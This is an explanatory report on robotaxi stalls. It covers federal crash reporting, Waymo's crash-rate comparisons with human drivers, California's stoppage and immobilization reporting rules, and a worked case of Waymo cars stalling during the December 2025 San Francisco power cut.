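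The company has to report a crash only if the automated driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. How long the car had been stopped doesn't matter. A crash into a robotaxi that has blocked a lane for an hour still falls under the order if the system is running, but not if the system shut down a minute before the crash.

A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leaves a vehicle needing a tow, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Other crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is probably lower, the company has to report the crash only if no other vehicle was involved or its car struck another vehicle or object.

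The table applies these rules to some invented stalls.

| What happens | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi blocks a lane for an hour and nobody hits anything | No |
| It blocks an ambulance and the patient dies | No, because there was no impact |
| A driver bumps into it, causing $800 of damage and no injuries | No |
| A driver hits it and goes to hospital | Yes, within five days |
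| A driver swerves round it and hits another car, causing $5,000 of damage | Yes, if the stall contributed or someone alleges that it did |
| The same swerve causes $800 of damage and no injuries | No |

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency set the $1,000 reporting threshold partly to exclude crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. Before June 2025, a needless stop that led to even a scratched bumper made the company's record slightly worse, but now it usually doesn't. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, but it expects the serious cases to be reported anyway because they involve injuries or airbag deployments. It declined to require reports of near misses, though it can still investigate incidents without a crash, as it did with Cruise's immobilised cars.

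A case from October 2025 shows how a stall can become reportable under the order. A routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The car stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, but the company reported the crash. The order would not have required a report of the stall if the SUV had also got past.

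A company also has to know about a crash before it can report it. It can easily tell when someone hits its car, but a collision at the back of the queue behind a stalled car, out of range of the sensors, is much harder to detect. The order counts news stories and complaints as notice, which helps only if somebody connects the collision with the stall. Even a reported crash may be hard to interpret, because companies can ask to keep the written account of it confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) criticises this practice. Without that account, a reader may learn that the robotaxi was stationary but not whether it was waiting at a red light or had stalled.

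### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so its data give crash counts but not crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may report more crashes because its cars drive further. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and uses it to compare its cars with human drivers. The newest figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026.

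The numerator is the number of Waymos in crashes of a given severity, whoever was at fault, based on the company's reports under the federal order. It leaves out Waymos parked in a proper space and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The denominator is miles driven without a human driver, with or without passengers. The comparison covers only surface streets.

Waymo calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same areas. It raises the rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are not reported to the police, and it gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

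The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported only 22% of them to the police. They calculated rates for Waymo alone because the other companies do not publish their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

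| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: crashes with any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: crashes with an airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Waymo: crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes with any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

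The two sets of injury rates differ greatly, partly because Teoh and colleagues did not add unreported human crashes and excluded minor Waymo ones. Both sets still give almost the same percentage reduction, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in crashes. The agreement is weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes and the rates in the IIHS study imply about 76%.

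Waymo reasonably leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases also omit human drivers whose cars weren't touched, and counting such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair. But if robotaxis stall more often than people stop for no reason, they may cause more of these crashes, and the comparison would not show it. When addressing unexpected stops, Waymo notes that its figures include drivers who hit a stopped Waymo. The figures still leave out drivers who avoid the Waymo and hit someone else. The US 101 crash is excluded for that reason and because it happened on a freeway.

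This gap is probably small. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only two of them involved no contact with the Waymo. Increasing Waymo's injury total by the same proportion would leave the reduction at about 82%. The real number of no-contact crashes may be higher if Waymo does not hear about some of them, but it would have to be many times higher to change the comparison much.

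The 2025 amendment creates another gap by exempting some crashes with alleged injuries. If a driver bumps a stalled robotaxi and a passenger has a sore neck but does not go to hospital, the company doesn't have to report the crash as long as the damage is under $1,000 and nobody needs a tow. Waymo still describes every crash with an alleged injury as reportable, and it may report these crashes anyway.

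The denominator of the crash rate, miles driven, makes little difference, since a stalled car adds no miles. But if a worker has to drive the car out of a difficult spot, those miles do not count as driverless, and neither would a crash on the way. If a fleet stalls at every awkward set of roadworks, its driverless record therefore excludes some of the hardest driving.

### Whether the crash rate is a target

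When people optimise for a measure, it can become a worse guide to the goal it stands for. This is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a school that drills its pupils for one exam may raise their marks without teaching them much more. Crash rates could cause needless stalls in this way only if developers treat the rate as a target, stopping improves the rate, and developers use it to choose their designs.

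Waymo clearly wants the public to judge it by its crash rate. It cited a version of that rate to Senator Markey when he asked about remote assistance. In June Waymo (2026) announced reductions of 94% in crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% in injury crashes, "regardless of who was at fault". Officials pay attention to such figures too. After the IIHS study came out, Smart Cities Dive quoted the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association contrasting viral videos and isolated incidents with the data. The same article mentioned that Waymos had impeded emergency vehicles, but suggested that news of such incidents might be obscuring the bigger picture. A low crash rate can make stalls look less important.

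No American regulator appears to require companies to meet a particular crash rate to keep a permit. NHTSA collects crash reports to find defects and declined to use them to score companies. Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for companies that do not publish their mileage. The crash rate is therefore a public target for Waymo, and at most a weak one for its American competitors.

### Whether stopping improves the crash rate

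Stopping prevents some crashes and causes others. In the earlier example, where the chance q that stopping leads to a crash was 1 in 20,000, the car should have stopped when the risk of driving on exceeded about 1 in 6,700. A developer that only wanted to minimize crashes would ignore the delay from stopping and have the car stop when that risk exceeded 1 in 20,000, a third of the earlier threshold.

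The threshold falls further if the total leaves out some of the crashes that stalls cause. If half of those crashes don't involve contact with the stalled car, and so aren't counted, the threshold would be 1 in 40,000. If the total included only crashes that were the robotaxi's fault, and the driver behind was always blamed, the developer would have the car stop at the slightest doubt.

The number of crashes into stationary robotaxis suggests that q matters. In the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of 736 crashes. Most were trivial, and Teoh and colleagues thought a person would or might have reported only 14% of them. But the car was also stationary in 28 of Waymo's 64 more serious driverless crashes. Drivers still ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, though with only 13 such crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from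 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

Waymo's own figures show the same pattern. Front-to-rear collisions, which often happen to stationary cars, make up 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes, or nearly half. They would make up about a sixth for human drivers covering the same distance. Waymo has only halved these collisions compared with human drivers, but it has nearly eliminated injury crashes at junctions, with 15 where human drivers would have had 404.

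Some of these collisions happened during stops that any car has to make, such as at red lights. In 48 of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light, in 13 it was moving, and in six it was giving way. Only a few of the 78 crashes involved a stop that looked unnecessary, including two in which the Waymo may have braked for something that wasn't there. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, though, they were almost always too cautious.

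A measure of fault would hide more of the effect of needless stops. In the more serious crashes of the IIHS sample, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in only 14%. Careful readers can partly correct for this. Among front-to-rear crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in about 6% but probably the main contributor in 13%, so they must have held it responsible for some crashes in which it was hit from behind. Insurance claims are a cruder guide. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. A driver who runs into the back of a stalled car will seldom win a claim against its owner, so needless stops would barely affect those numbers.

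Injury counts also make stopping look safer because robotaxis often travel empty. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, and 81% of the crashes with an empty car damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with passengers. A collision with an empty stalled car is therefore less likely to add to the injury count.

Stopping can improve the crash rate, but a single stop improves it very little. Suppose that each extra stall lowers the chance of an injury crash by 1 in 20,000, after allowing for the crashes that stalls cause. To cut its injury crashes by a tenth, Waymo would have needed about 360,000 extra stalls over 271 million miles, or one every 750 miles. For stalls to explain its whole advantage over human drivers, its cars would have had to stall every 16 miles. If each stall prevented far more risk, fewer would be needed, but many of those stops would also be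 justified. Either way, the advantage must come mostly from better driving.

### Whether developers choose designs by the crash rate

Waymo says it tests each new version of its software against acceptance criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. It says it uses the published crash rates as a check afterwards, not to decide whether software is ready for release. The company has an interest in describing its process this way, but the mileage needed to compare versions supports its account. To tell apart two versions whose injury-crash rates differ by a tenth, Waymo would have to drive each one about 2.2 billion miles, by the usual statistical standards. At its pace in the spring of 2026, roughly 50 million miles a quarter, that would take 11 years per version. The published figures pool all versions for much the same reason.

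Developers could still select designs on crashes indirectly, through simulation. A simulator can run millions of difficult scenes overnight, and engineers who prefer the version with the fewest simulated collisions may favour needless stops without noticing. Some of the academic benchmarks described earlier had this flaw. Waymo compares its collision avoidance with that of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, but it does not disclose how much weight it gives to delay when deciding whether to release software. It may well give delay some weight, because it made its cars more assertive in 2025 after finding that passive driving caused disruption.

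Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) comes closer to saying that the company uses its safety record to design its cars. It lists principles that it says shape how Waymo builds its AI and are "validated by our safety data". One is that a car needs several kinds of sensor. Crash data from hundreds of millions of miles can confirm a broad choice like that, but they are far too coarse to set a stopping threshold.

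The claim about crash statistics is the weakest part of the case. A developer may well fear that a single terrible crash would end its business, and that fear could make the threshold for stopping much lower. But this is a fear of penalties and blame, which would exist even if nobody published a crash rate.

### California's disengagement reports

California has abandoned one widely used measure of self-driving cars, the number of disengagements. Companies testing there had to report each time autonomous mode switched off, often because a test driver took over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the count included precautionary and routine interventions, so a test driver who took over just to be safe added to it in the same way as a software failure.

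Outsiders could rank companies by dividing each company's test miles by its disengagements. A company can raise this number without improving its software by testing on quiet roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, though waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. The measure therefore gave companies a reason to be less cautious, whereas critics suspect that crash rates make them too cautious.

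California dropped the reports after commenters complained that companies were over-reporting routine deactivations and the California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The state did not give manipulation as a reason, so the case is better evidence of a measure that was poor from the start than of one that the Goodhart effect ruined. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the new rules had been approved on 28 April. They require a report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably.

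That definition removes a lot of noise but requires more judgement, because someone has to decide whether the system failed or the driver was merely careful. Stalls raise the same difficulty, since a regulator that counted every unplanned stop would penalise sensible ones too, much as the old reports penalised careful test drivers. California collects separate reports on driverless cars that become immobilised, and their usefulness depends on how well they distinguish bad stops from good ones.

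### Harm that goes uncounted and harm that the measure encourages

Crash statistics omit nearly all the harm that stalls do, but that omission alone gives no one a reason to cause it. The statistics reward a stall only if driving on would have carried a higher risk of a crash that counts. In 2022, the Cruise cars blocked streets when they lost contact with a server. The crash rate did not include that disruption, but the cars had not stopped to avoid a collision that would have raised the rate.

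Stopping and staying stopped also affect crash statistics differently. At confusing roadworks, a car gets most of the safety benefit of stopping as soon as it is stationary. Unless moving off is itself dangerous, waiting another 15 minutes will not improve the company's crash rate and may worsen it, since each passing driver might hit the car. Crash statistics might therefore help explain why robotaxis stop so readily, but they are a poor explanation for long stalls, which cause most of the delay.

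Crash statistics can miss the harm of staying put even when they record the crash. Understanding AI reported that a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot and then stood on it for more than eight minutes. The injury counts as one crash, as it would have if the car had rolled off after eight seconds, so the crash rate did not encourage the car to stay there but would not reward the company for getting it off his foot sooner.

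The remedies differ as well. If the crash rate just leaves out a harm, publishing that harm beside it gives the developer a reason to reduce it, and better software or quicker retrieval of stopped cars can do this without causing more crashes. If the crash rate rewards the harm, reducing it may raise the crash rate, and someone has to decide how many hours of delay are acceptable to prevent one crash.

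## Reading the reports that do count stalls

Two California agencies now require companies to report stalls even when there is no crash. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) counts stoppage events, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) counts vehicle immobilizations. The two categories overlap, but a robotaxi that blocks a street for half an hour can appear in only one of them.

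### What the commission counts

When the commission approved Cruise's expansion in 2023, companies did not yet have to report unplanned stops to it. It changed this in November 2024 with decision 24-11-002, in which the California Public Utilities Commission set out a three-part test. A stop is a stoppage event if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Did the car come to a complete stop?
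2. Was it unable to go on without outside assistance?
3. Did the stop last longer than the reporting threshold?

Outside assistance can be anything from a remote agent's answer to a firefighter driving the car away. Waiting at a red light, giving way and picking up passengers do not count as stoppage events. But if a car gets stuck after an ordinary stop, the event's duration is measured from when the car first came to rest. A robotaxi that waits 100 seconds at a red light and then 25 seconds for an agent's answer has a stoppage event of 125 seconds, although it held people up for only 25.

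Every quarter, companies report fleet-wide totals of stops lasting 30 seconds or more, along with an individual report for each stop of two minutes or more. A stop that needs in-person help goes into the fleet totals however short it is.

An individual report has to include:

- when the car stopped, when the stop ended, and the coordinates
- whether the car was more than 18 inches from the kerb or within 7.5 feet of a railway, and whether it blocked a travel lane, public transport, or a route for cyclists or pedestrians
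- whether it blocked a fire station or the path of a vehicle with lights and sirens on, or stood inside an emergency scene
- whether a passenger was on board and completed the ride, or was waiting for the car
- whether the car drove on after remote guidance or someone had to come, who removed it, and when the company's staff set out and arrived
- the number of any federal crash report connected with the stop

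With the last item, a reader could check whether a stationary robotaxi in the federal crash data had stalled.

The list has two weak points. The commission's explanation of the fields includes blocking a junction, but its formal order does not. This may not matter much, because a car stuck in a junction would still count as blocking a travel lane, and staff can add fields without a new decision. More seriously, no field records the cause of a stop. A failed sensor, a lost connection and an overcautious planner can all produce the same entry, so the reports alone cannot show whether a company's cars stop too readily or cannot understand the road.

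The fleet totals give the number of cars removed, the number that staff restarted on the spot, and the average times until staff arrived and until the stop ended. They also give the average and median length of all stops of 30 seconds or more, and the percentage of them that ended in removal. The decision doesn't list the total number of these stops, but a reader can estimate it. If a company removed 40 cars and this was 4% of its stops, it had about 1,000 stops.

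### The dispute over what to count

In May 2023 the commission's staff proposed that companies report every minimal risk condition, even a harmless one, with a written description of each. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only those in which someone had to retrieve the car. The industry's trade association argued that data on minimal risk conditions had nothing to do with safety. San Francisco thought a report of every request for remote assistance could be helpful, and also wanted companies to report all their past unplanned stops.

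The companies' proposal would have missed most stalls. On the day of the December 2025 power cut, for example, Waymo's cars drove themselves away from over 96% of their stoppages. But the city's proposal would have produced a huge number of trivial reports, since Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions before an agent responds. The commission counted every kind of help but used the two time thresholds to exclude the briefest stops. It also rejected Waymo's suggestion to count only stops with a passenger on board, because an empty car may be on its way to pick someone up.

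Waymo also argued that nobody can always be certain a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop, and it repeated this objection in a filing on 30 January (Waymo, 2026). The objection is reasonable, because the second question in the test is about what would have happened without the agent, and a car that gets an answer after two minutes might have moved off by itself a few seconds later.

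The uncertainty could distort the count in either direction. Waymo said its total for the power cut might include cars waiting in ordinary congestion, which suggests that it reports doubtful cases. Another company could leave out the same kinds of stops because it decided that its cars had not needed help. Anyone comparing two companies would need to know how each applies the second question.

The commission avoided the problem from January to March 2025. In that quarter, companies already in its deployment programme had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help, and did not have to supply fleet totals. The full test applied from April, so a fall in the number of reports between that quarter and the next could come entirely from the change in definition.

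### What the DMV counts

The California DMV's rules, approved on 28 April 2026, use a narrower category. Its *Order to Adopt* defines a vehicle immobilization as "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" by a car "operating in a driverless configuration". The car must also be unable to continue driving and need someone to retrieve or drive it. The driver can be "a human driver at the scene or a remote driver".

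The last part replaced a vaguer phrase in a draft of the rules, the California DMV's *Express Terms*, which had covered any stop that "requires manual intervention". That might have included a remote agent clicking on a suggested path. Under the final rules, only retrieving or driving the car counts. The California DMV separately defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a car information or advice without driving it. A stop that ends because of that advice is not an immobilization, however long it lasted.

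As a result, the count depends on how a company gets its cars moving. Suppose robotaxis from two companies are stuck behind the same fallen tree. One company's agent steers its car around the tree remotely, while the other's suggests a path for its car to follow. Only the first company has to report an immobilization, although both cars may have blocked the lane for the same time. The commission would treat both cars as having received outside assistance.

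The definition sets no minimum duration, so even a very short stop counts if someone has to drive the car away. It covers only stops in active travel lanes, a term the rules' list of definitions does not explain, so it is unclear whether a car stuck in a cycle lane or at a bus stop counts.

Companies testing driverless cars report monthly, and those with a deployment permit, including commercial robotaxi services, report quarterly. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. Companies still testing must include braking events in their monthly reports, but deployed fleets do not have to report them. Needless hard braking by a commercial robotaxi may therefore appear in neither agency's reports unless the car gets stuck or someone hits it.

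### Three stops in both systems

Suppose three robotaxis carrying passengers get stuck in travel lanes. The first waits 90 seconds for an agent's answer, then drives on. The second drives on after four minutes, when an agent suggests a path. The third stays stuck for 50 minutes until a tow truck takes it away.

| Stop | Commission's fleet totals | Commission's individual report | DMV immobilization |
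|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, ended by an agent's answer | Yes | No | No |
| Four minutes, ended by a suggested path | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 minutes, ended by a tow truck | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fleet totals would show an average of 18.5 minutes, a median of four minutes and a removal rate of 33%. The towed car accounts for 90% of the time the three cars spent stopped. If the median falls over a year while the average rises, the company is probably ending short stops sooner, but its long ones have become longer or more common.

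Small changes to the example would change what gets counted. If the second car had moved off after four minutes without any help, neither agency would count the stop, although the drivers behind would have waited just as long. If a police officer had got into the first car after 20 seconds and driven it to the kerb, the stop would count as an immobilization and go into the commission's fleet totals, but it would not need an individual report.

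The DMV's definition could also give companies a reason to choose the slower of two solutions. A company has to report an immobilization if it sends a worker to drive a stuck car away after five minutes, but not if it leaves the car in the lane for 40 minutes until an agent finds a path. This would matter only if the company cared about its immobilization count, for example because officials used it to compare fleets. Anyone who could see the commission's reports would be able to see the longer stop.

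### What neither count shows

The commission's reports on stalls show that a car blocked a lane, but not how many people were stuck behind it or for how long. A four-minute stop on an empty street at 3 a.m. can look the same as one in rush-hour traffic, apart from the time and place. Someone with traffic data could estimate the delay from the coordinates and times, unless the company has blacked them out.

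City records do not fill this gap. SFMTA, which runs San Francisco's streets and public transport, explained in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that staff keep records to deliver services, not to measure the effects of robotaxis. During an emergency, staff put their main work first, so the records are likely to be least complete when stalls do the most harm.

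The commission also counts only stops in passenger service. For collision reports, it defines passenger service as carrying a passenger, driving to pick one up, or being available to book. If the same definition applies to stoppage reports, a car that gets stuck while returning to the depot after the company suspends service may not count. Companies in the commission's pilot programme are exempt unless they give more than 300 rides in a quarter. The DMV's rules cover many of these cases, along with driverless trucks and privately owned cars, but only if someone has to retrieve or drive the vehicle.

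A count also needs a denominator, because a fleet that doubles in size will probably have more stalls even if its software improves. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires companies with deployment permits to report the miles each car drives in autonomous mode every quarter. These miles are a suitable denominator for the DMV's own count, but dividing the commission's stoppage events by them would give too low a rate, because the miles include driving outside passenger service. If that driving made up a fifth of a fleet's miles, the rate would be a fifth too low.

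### Who can see the reports

When the commission adopted its stoppage rules, it announced that the data would "inform public understanding" of how interruptions to robotaxi service affect safety (CPUC, 2024), but it did not decide which data would be public. San Francisco had asked for a list specifying in advance whether each type of data would be public. The commission instead kept its general procedure, under which a company claims confidentiality and defends the claim, and postponed ruling on any claims. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* tells companies that claim confidentiality to supply a second version for publication, with individual cells redacted.

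The companies justify withholding the figures by citing trade secrecy, privacy and the risk that the public will misread them. Privacy is a weak reason to hide where an empty car got stuck, and the local taxi workers' group pointed out that there is no human driver to protect. Trade secrecy is a more plausible reason to withhold a complete dataset than to withhold any one stop. Anyone in the street can see a stalled robotaxi, but competitors might use a map of every stall to find where a company's software has trouble. Trade secrecy doesn't justify hiding the total number of stalls, from which a competitor would learn very little.

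Readers could misread these reports, because the definition can include many harmless stops. They can allow for that if they have the length and location of each stop. With only a total, they can't tell a 125-second wait that began at a red light from a car blocking a fire engine.

SFMTA complained in February 2026 that the confidentiality claims kept the city from seeing the detailed reports. It wanted to look for patterns, such as depots too close to important emergency facilities, and use them in disaster exercises. It asked the commission to reject the claims quickly, and warned that ride-hailing companies had been litigating similar arguments for more than a decade.

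### What companies have published so far

The best public count of stoppage events covers a single day. Waymo at first declined to say how many cars stalled in the power cut, but on 30 January 2026 it disclosed 1,593 stoppage events, each lasting two minutes or more. It called the disclosure voluntary and maintained its claim that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports are confidential.

Outside groups have compiled the files that the commission posts, but these compilations provide little information on stalls. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists Waymo's trips, collisions and complaints for each quarter of 2025 but gives no stoppage counts. Platform Aeronaut, whose tracker extends to the second quarter of 2026, notes that some values are redacted or unpublished. There is no known published total of stoppage events for an ordinary quarter, or of the DMV's immobilization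 reports, which companies did not have to submit until late August 2026.

Complaints are a poor substitute for counts of stalls. Robotaxi Tracker's figures imply about 480 complaints of all kinds in California in the last quarter of 2025, while Waymo had more than three times that many stoppage events in part of one city on the day of the power cut. Many of those stops may have bothered nobody, but few people who get stuck behind a robotaxi are likely to file a complaint.

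Local rates are even harder to calculate. Waymo stopped disclosing its local trip numbers in 2025, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* from San Francisco's county transport planners (SFCTA). Even if the commission released the number of stoppage events in San Francisco, outsiders could not divide it by the number of rides there.

The commission and the DMV can use the reports without publishing them, so a high number of stalls could still damage a developer's relations with the agencies that control its permits. But the commission's decision sets no limit on stoppage events, and customers, journalists and city officials cannot compare Waymo's stall rate with its crash rate. The reports therefore do little so far to offset the public attention that crash figures receive.

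### Whether the 2026 rulemaking changes this

The commission opened a new rulemaking, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. Waymo disclosed its power-cut figures in this proceeding after a judge asked how many cars had stopped and for how long. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the rulemaking to address. SFMTA wanted the commission to make disaster planning an early priority, with companies giving local authorities the number, length and location of their stoppages on request.

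The first proposed decision did neither of the things SFMTA had asked for. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which a commissioner proposed on 4 September, covers exemptions from older rules, the return of suspended permits, public maps of operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The next decision is to cover children travelling alone. Stoppage reports and their confidentiality are not on the list of topics for either decision, though the rulemaking remains open and the CPUC could take them up later.

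*CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required quarterly reports to the DMV that included unplanned stops. The DMV would have had to publish the reports in an open electronic format.

Regular stall reports seem to be rare outside California. The federal reporting order applies in every state but covers only crashes. Waymo's published crash record therefore covers several states, but even the confidential counts of its stalls come mainly from California.

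## Worked case: the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at them. Fortune reported that some stopped before the junction with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it, forcing drivers to swerve round them.

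This is the mass stall with the best public record. Waymo answered a judge's questions about it in a filing on 30 January 2026, and SFMTA replied two weeks later on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. Waymo was arguing against new rules that the city supported, but most of the figures from both sides come from vehicle logs and dispatch records.

### Hour by hour

| Time | Waymo's account | The city's records |
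|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some signals are already dark, and the cars cross them without notable trouble | |
| 2:20 p.m. | | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic, and firefighters have to move it |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts to bring cars back because its own buildings have lost power | 911 dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | |
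| 5:14 p.m. | | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Staff call again to ask when someone will move the car in the ambulance's way |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | | Reports of trouble with driverless cars peak |

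The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not report what happened to the patient. Near Grant Avenue, a Waymo blocked a second fire crew, and a dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that day. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo himself.

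Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and counted as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, though some of these were parked out of the way of traffic. At two minutes per stop, the cars stood still for a minimum of 53 hours in total. The real figure is probably much higher, but Waymo declined to tell a city hearing in March how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

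The rush of requests at 5 p.m. cannot explain every stall, because the fire crew encountered a stalled Waymo more than two hours earlier. Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because the cars still had to drive to a depot or a parking place, often through more dark junctions. Some of the evening's reports may also concern cars that had been stuck since before 5:55 p.m.

### Why the cars waited

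Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. These requests seem to differ from most, which the cars resolve before anyone replies.

The company didn't explain why the trouble began only after five hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that at the March hearing Chinmay Jain, its director of product for driving behaviour, blamed the scale of the blackout combined with "our system's cautious approach" to fully dark junctions. Nightfall may also have made the junctions harder to interpret, since the sun sets at about 5 p.m. in San Francisco in December, but Waymo's filing does not mention darkness.

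Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it plans remote staffing from past requests, sorted by city and time of day, and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That method works well in normal conditions, but not when a third of a city loses its traffic lights. Waymo also said that a request can go only to an agent certified for that type of question, so some of the 70 or so agents usually on duty may have been unable to help. Philip Koopman told Fortune that he saw a failure of operational management, not of software. His view fits the queue of requests well, but the software generated those requests because it needed confirmation.

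### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose 400 robotaxis are driving among dark signals and remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car sends a request after every 40 minutes of driving, ten requests arrive each minute and staff answer them within seconds. If conditions get worse and each car sends a request after every 16 minutes of driving, 25 arrive each minute and the queue grows by five cars a minute.

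The queue levels off at 80 cars because waiting cars send no new requests. The other 320 then send 20 requests a minute, which matches the 20 answered each minute. A car with 80 others ahead of it therefore waits four minutes.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute before a queue forms | Cars waiting once it levels off | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 10 | Almost none | Seconds |
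| 16 minutes | 25 | 80 | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 80 | 300 | 15 minutes |

Once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, waits jump from seconds to minutes. At 40 requests a minute, half the fleet is standing still. Doubling the staff or halving the requests would be just about enough for staff to keep up.

In each of the last three rows, staff answer 20 cars a minute, all of which have been stopped for more than two minutes. Each row therefore produces 1,200 stoppage events an hour, although the cars in the last row wait almost four times as long as those in the second. A total like Waymo's 1,593 shows that a queue formed but gives little idea of how long people were stuck.

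### One cautious car and hundreds of them

On an ordinary day, a car that waits ten seconds at a dark junction delays almost nobody, and the agent may notice a fire engine that the car has missed. A ten-minute wait holds people up for 60 times as long, which is hard to justify for a check on a junction that the car can already cross.

Each car that joined the queue also made other cars wait longer, because Waymo's cars depended on the same few dozen people. Human drivers hesitate at dark junctions too, but one driver's hesitation doesn't delay another across town. Traffic can usually pass one stopped car, but two or three at the same junction may block it completely. A quarter of the incidents the city recorded involved more than one driverless car. Smith suggested that such gridlock is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent instead of as part of a fleet.

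A better rule would account for the length of the queue for remote assistance. A car could wait only as long as the answer is likely to be worth the delay, then cross as it would at any four-way stop or find somewhere to pull over. Waymo's filing describes no such time limit. Its letter to Senator Markey says that a car that loses contact with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. On paper, then, the cars might have blocked the junctions less if they had lost contact with remote assistance than they did while waiting for overloaded staff to answer.

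On SAE's scale, a level 4 system reaches a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 system relies on a human to take over when it cannot continue. Smith also says that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live lane until remote help arrives, where a human driver would not pause. If regulators agreed, Waymo would have trouble justifying an empty driver's seat.

### What each record shows

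| Record | Entries for 20 December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Waymo's stoppage events | 1,593 |
| Cars retrieved by people | At least 63 |
| Incidents the city recorded | 42, against six the Saturday before |
| Fire department dispatch records | Three emergency responses affected |
| Public transport blocked | Seven of the 42 incidents, with one vehicle held up for 41 minutes |
| California DMV's list of collisions in testing | None for Waymo |
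| Federal crash reports | None with a clear link to the power cut |

The DMV did not yet have its category for immobilized vehicles, which could hardly have covered more than the cars that people retrieved.

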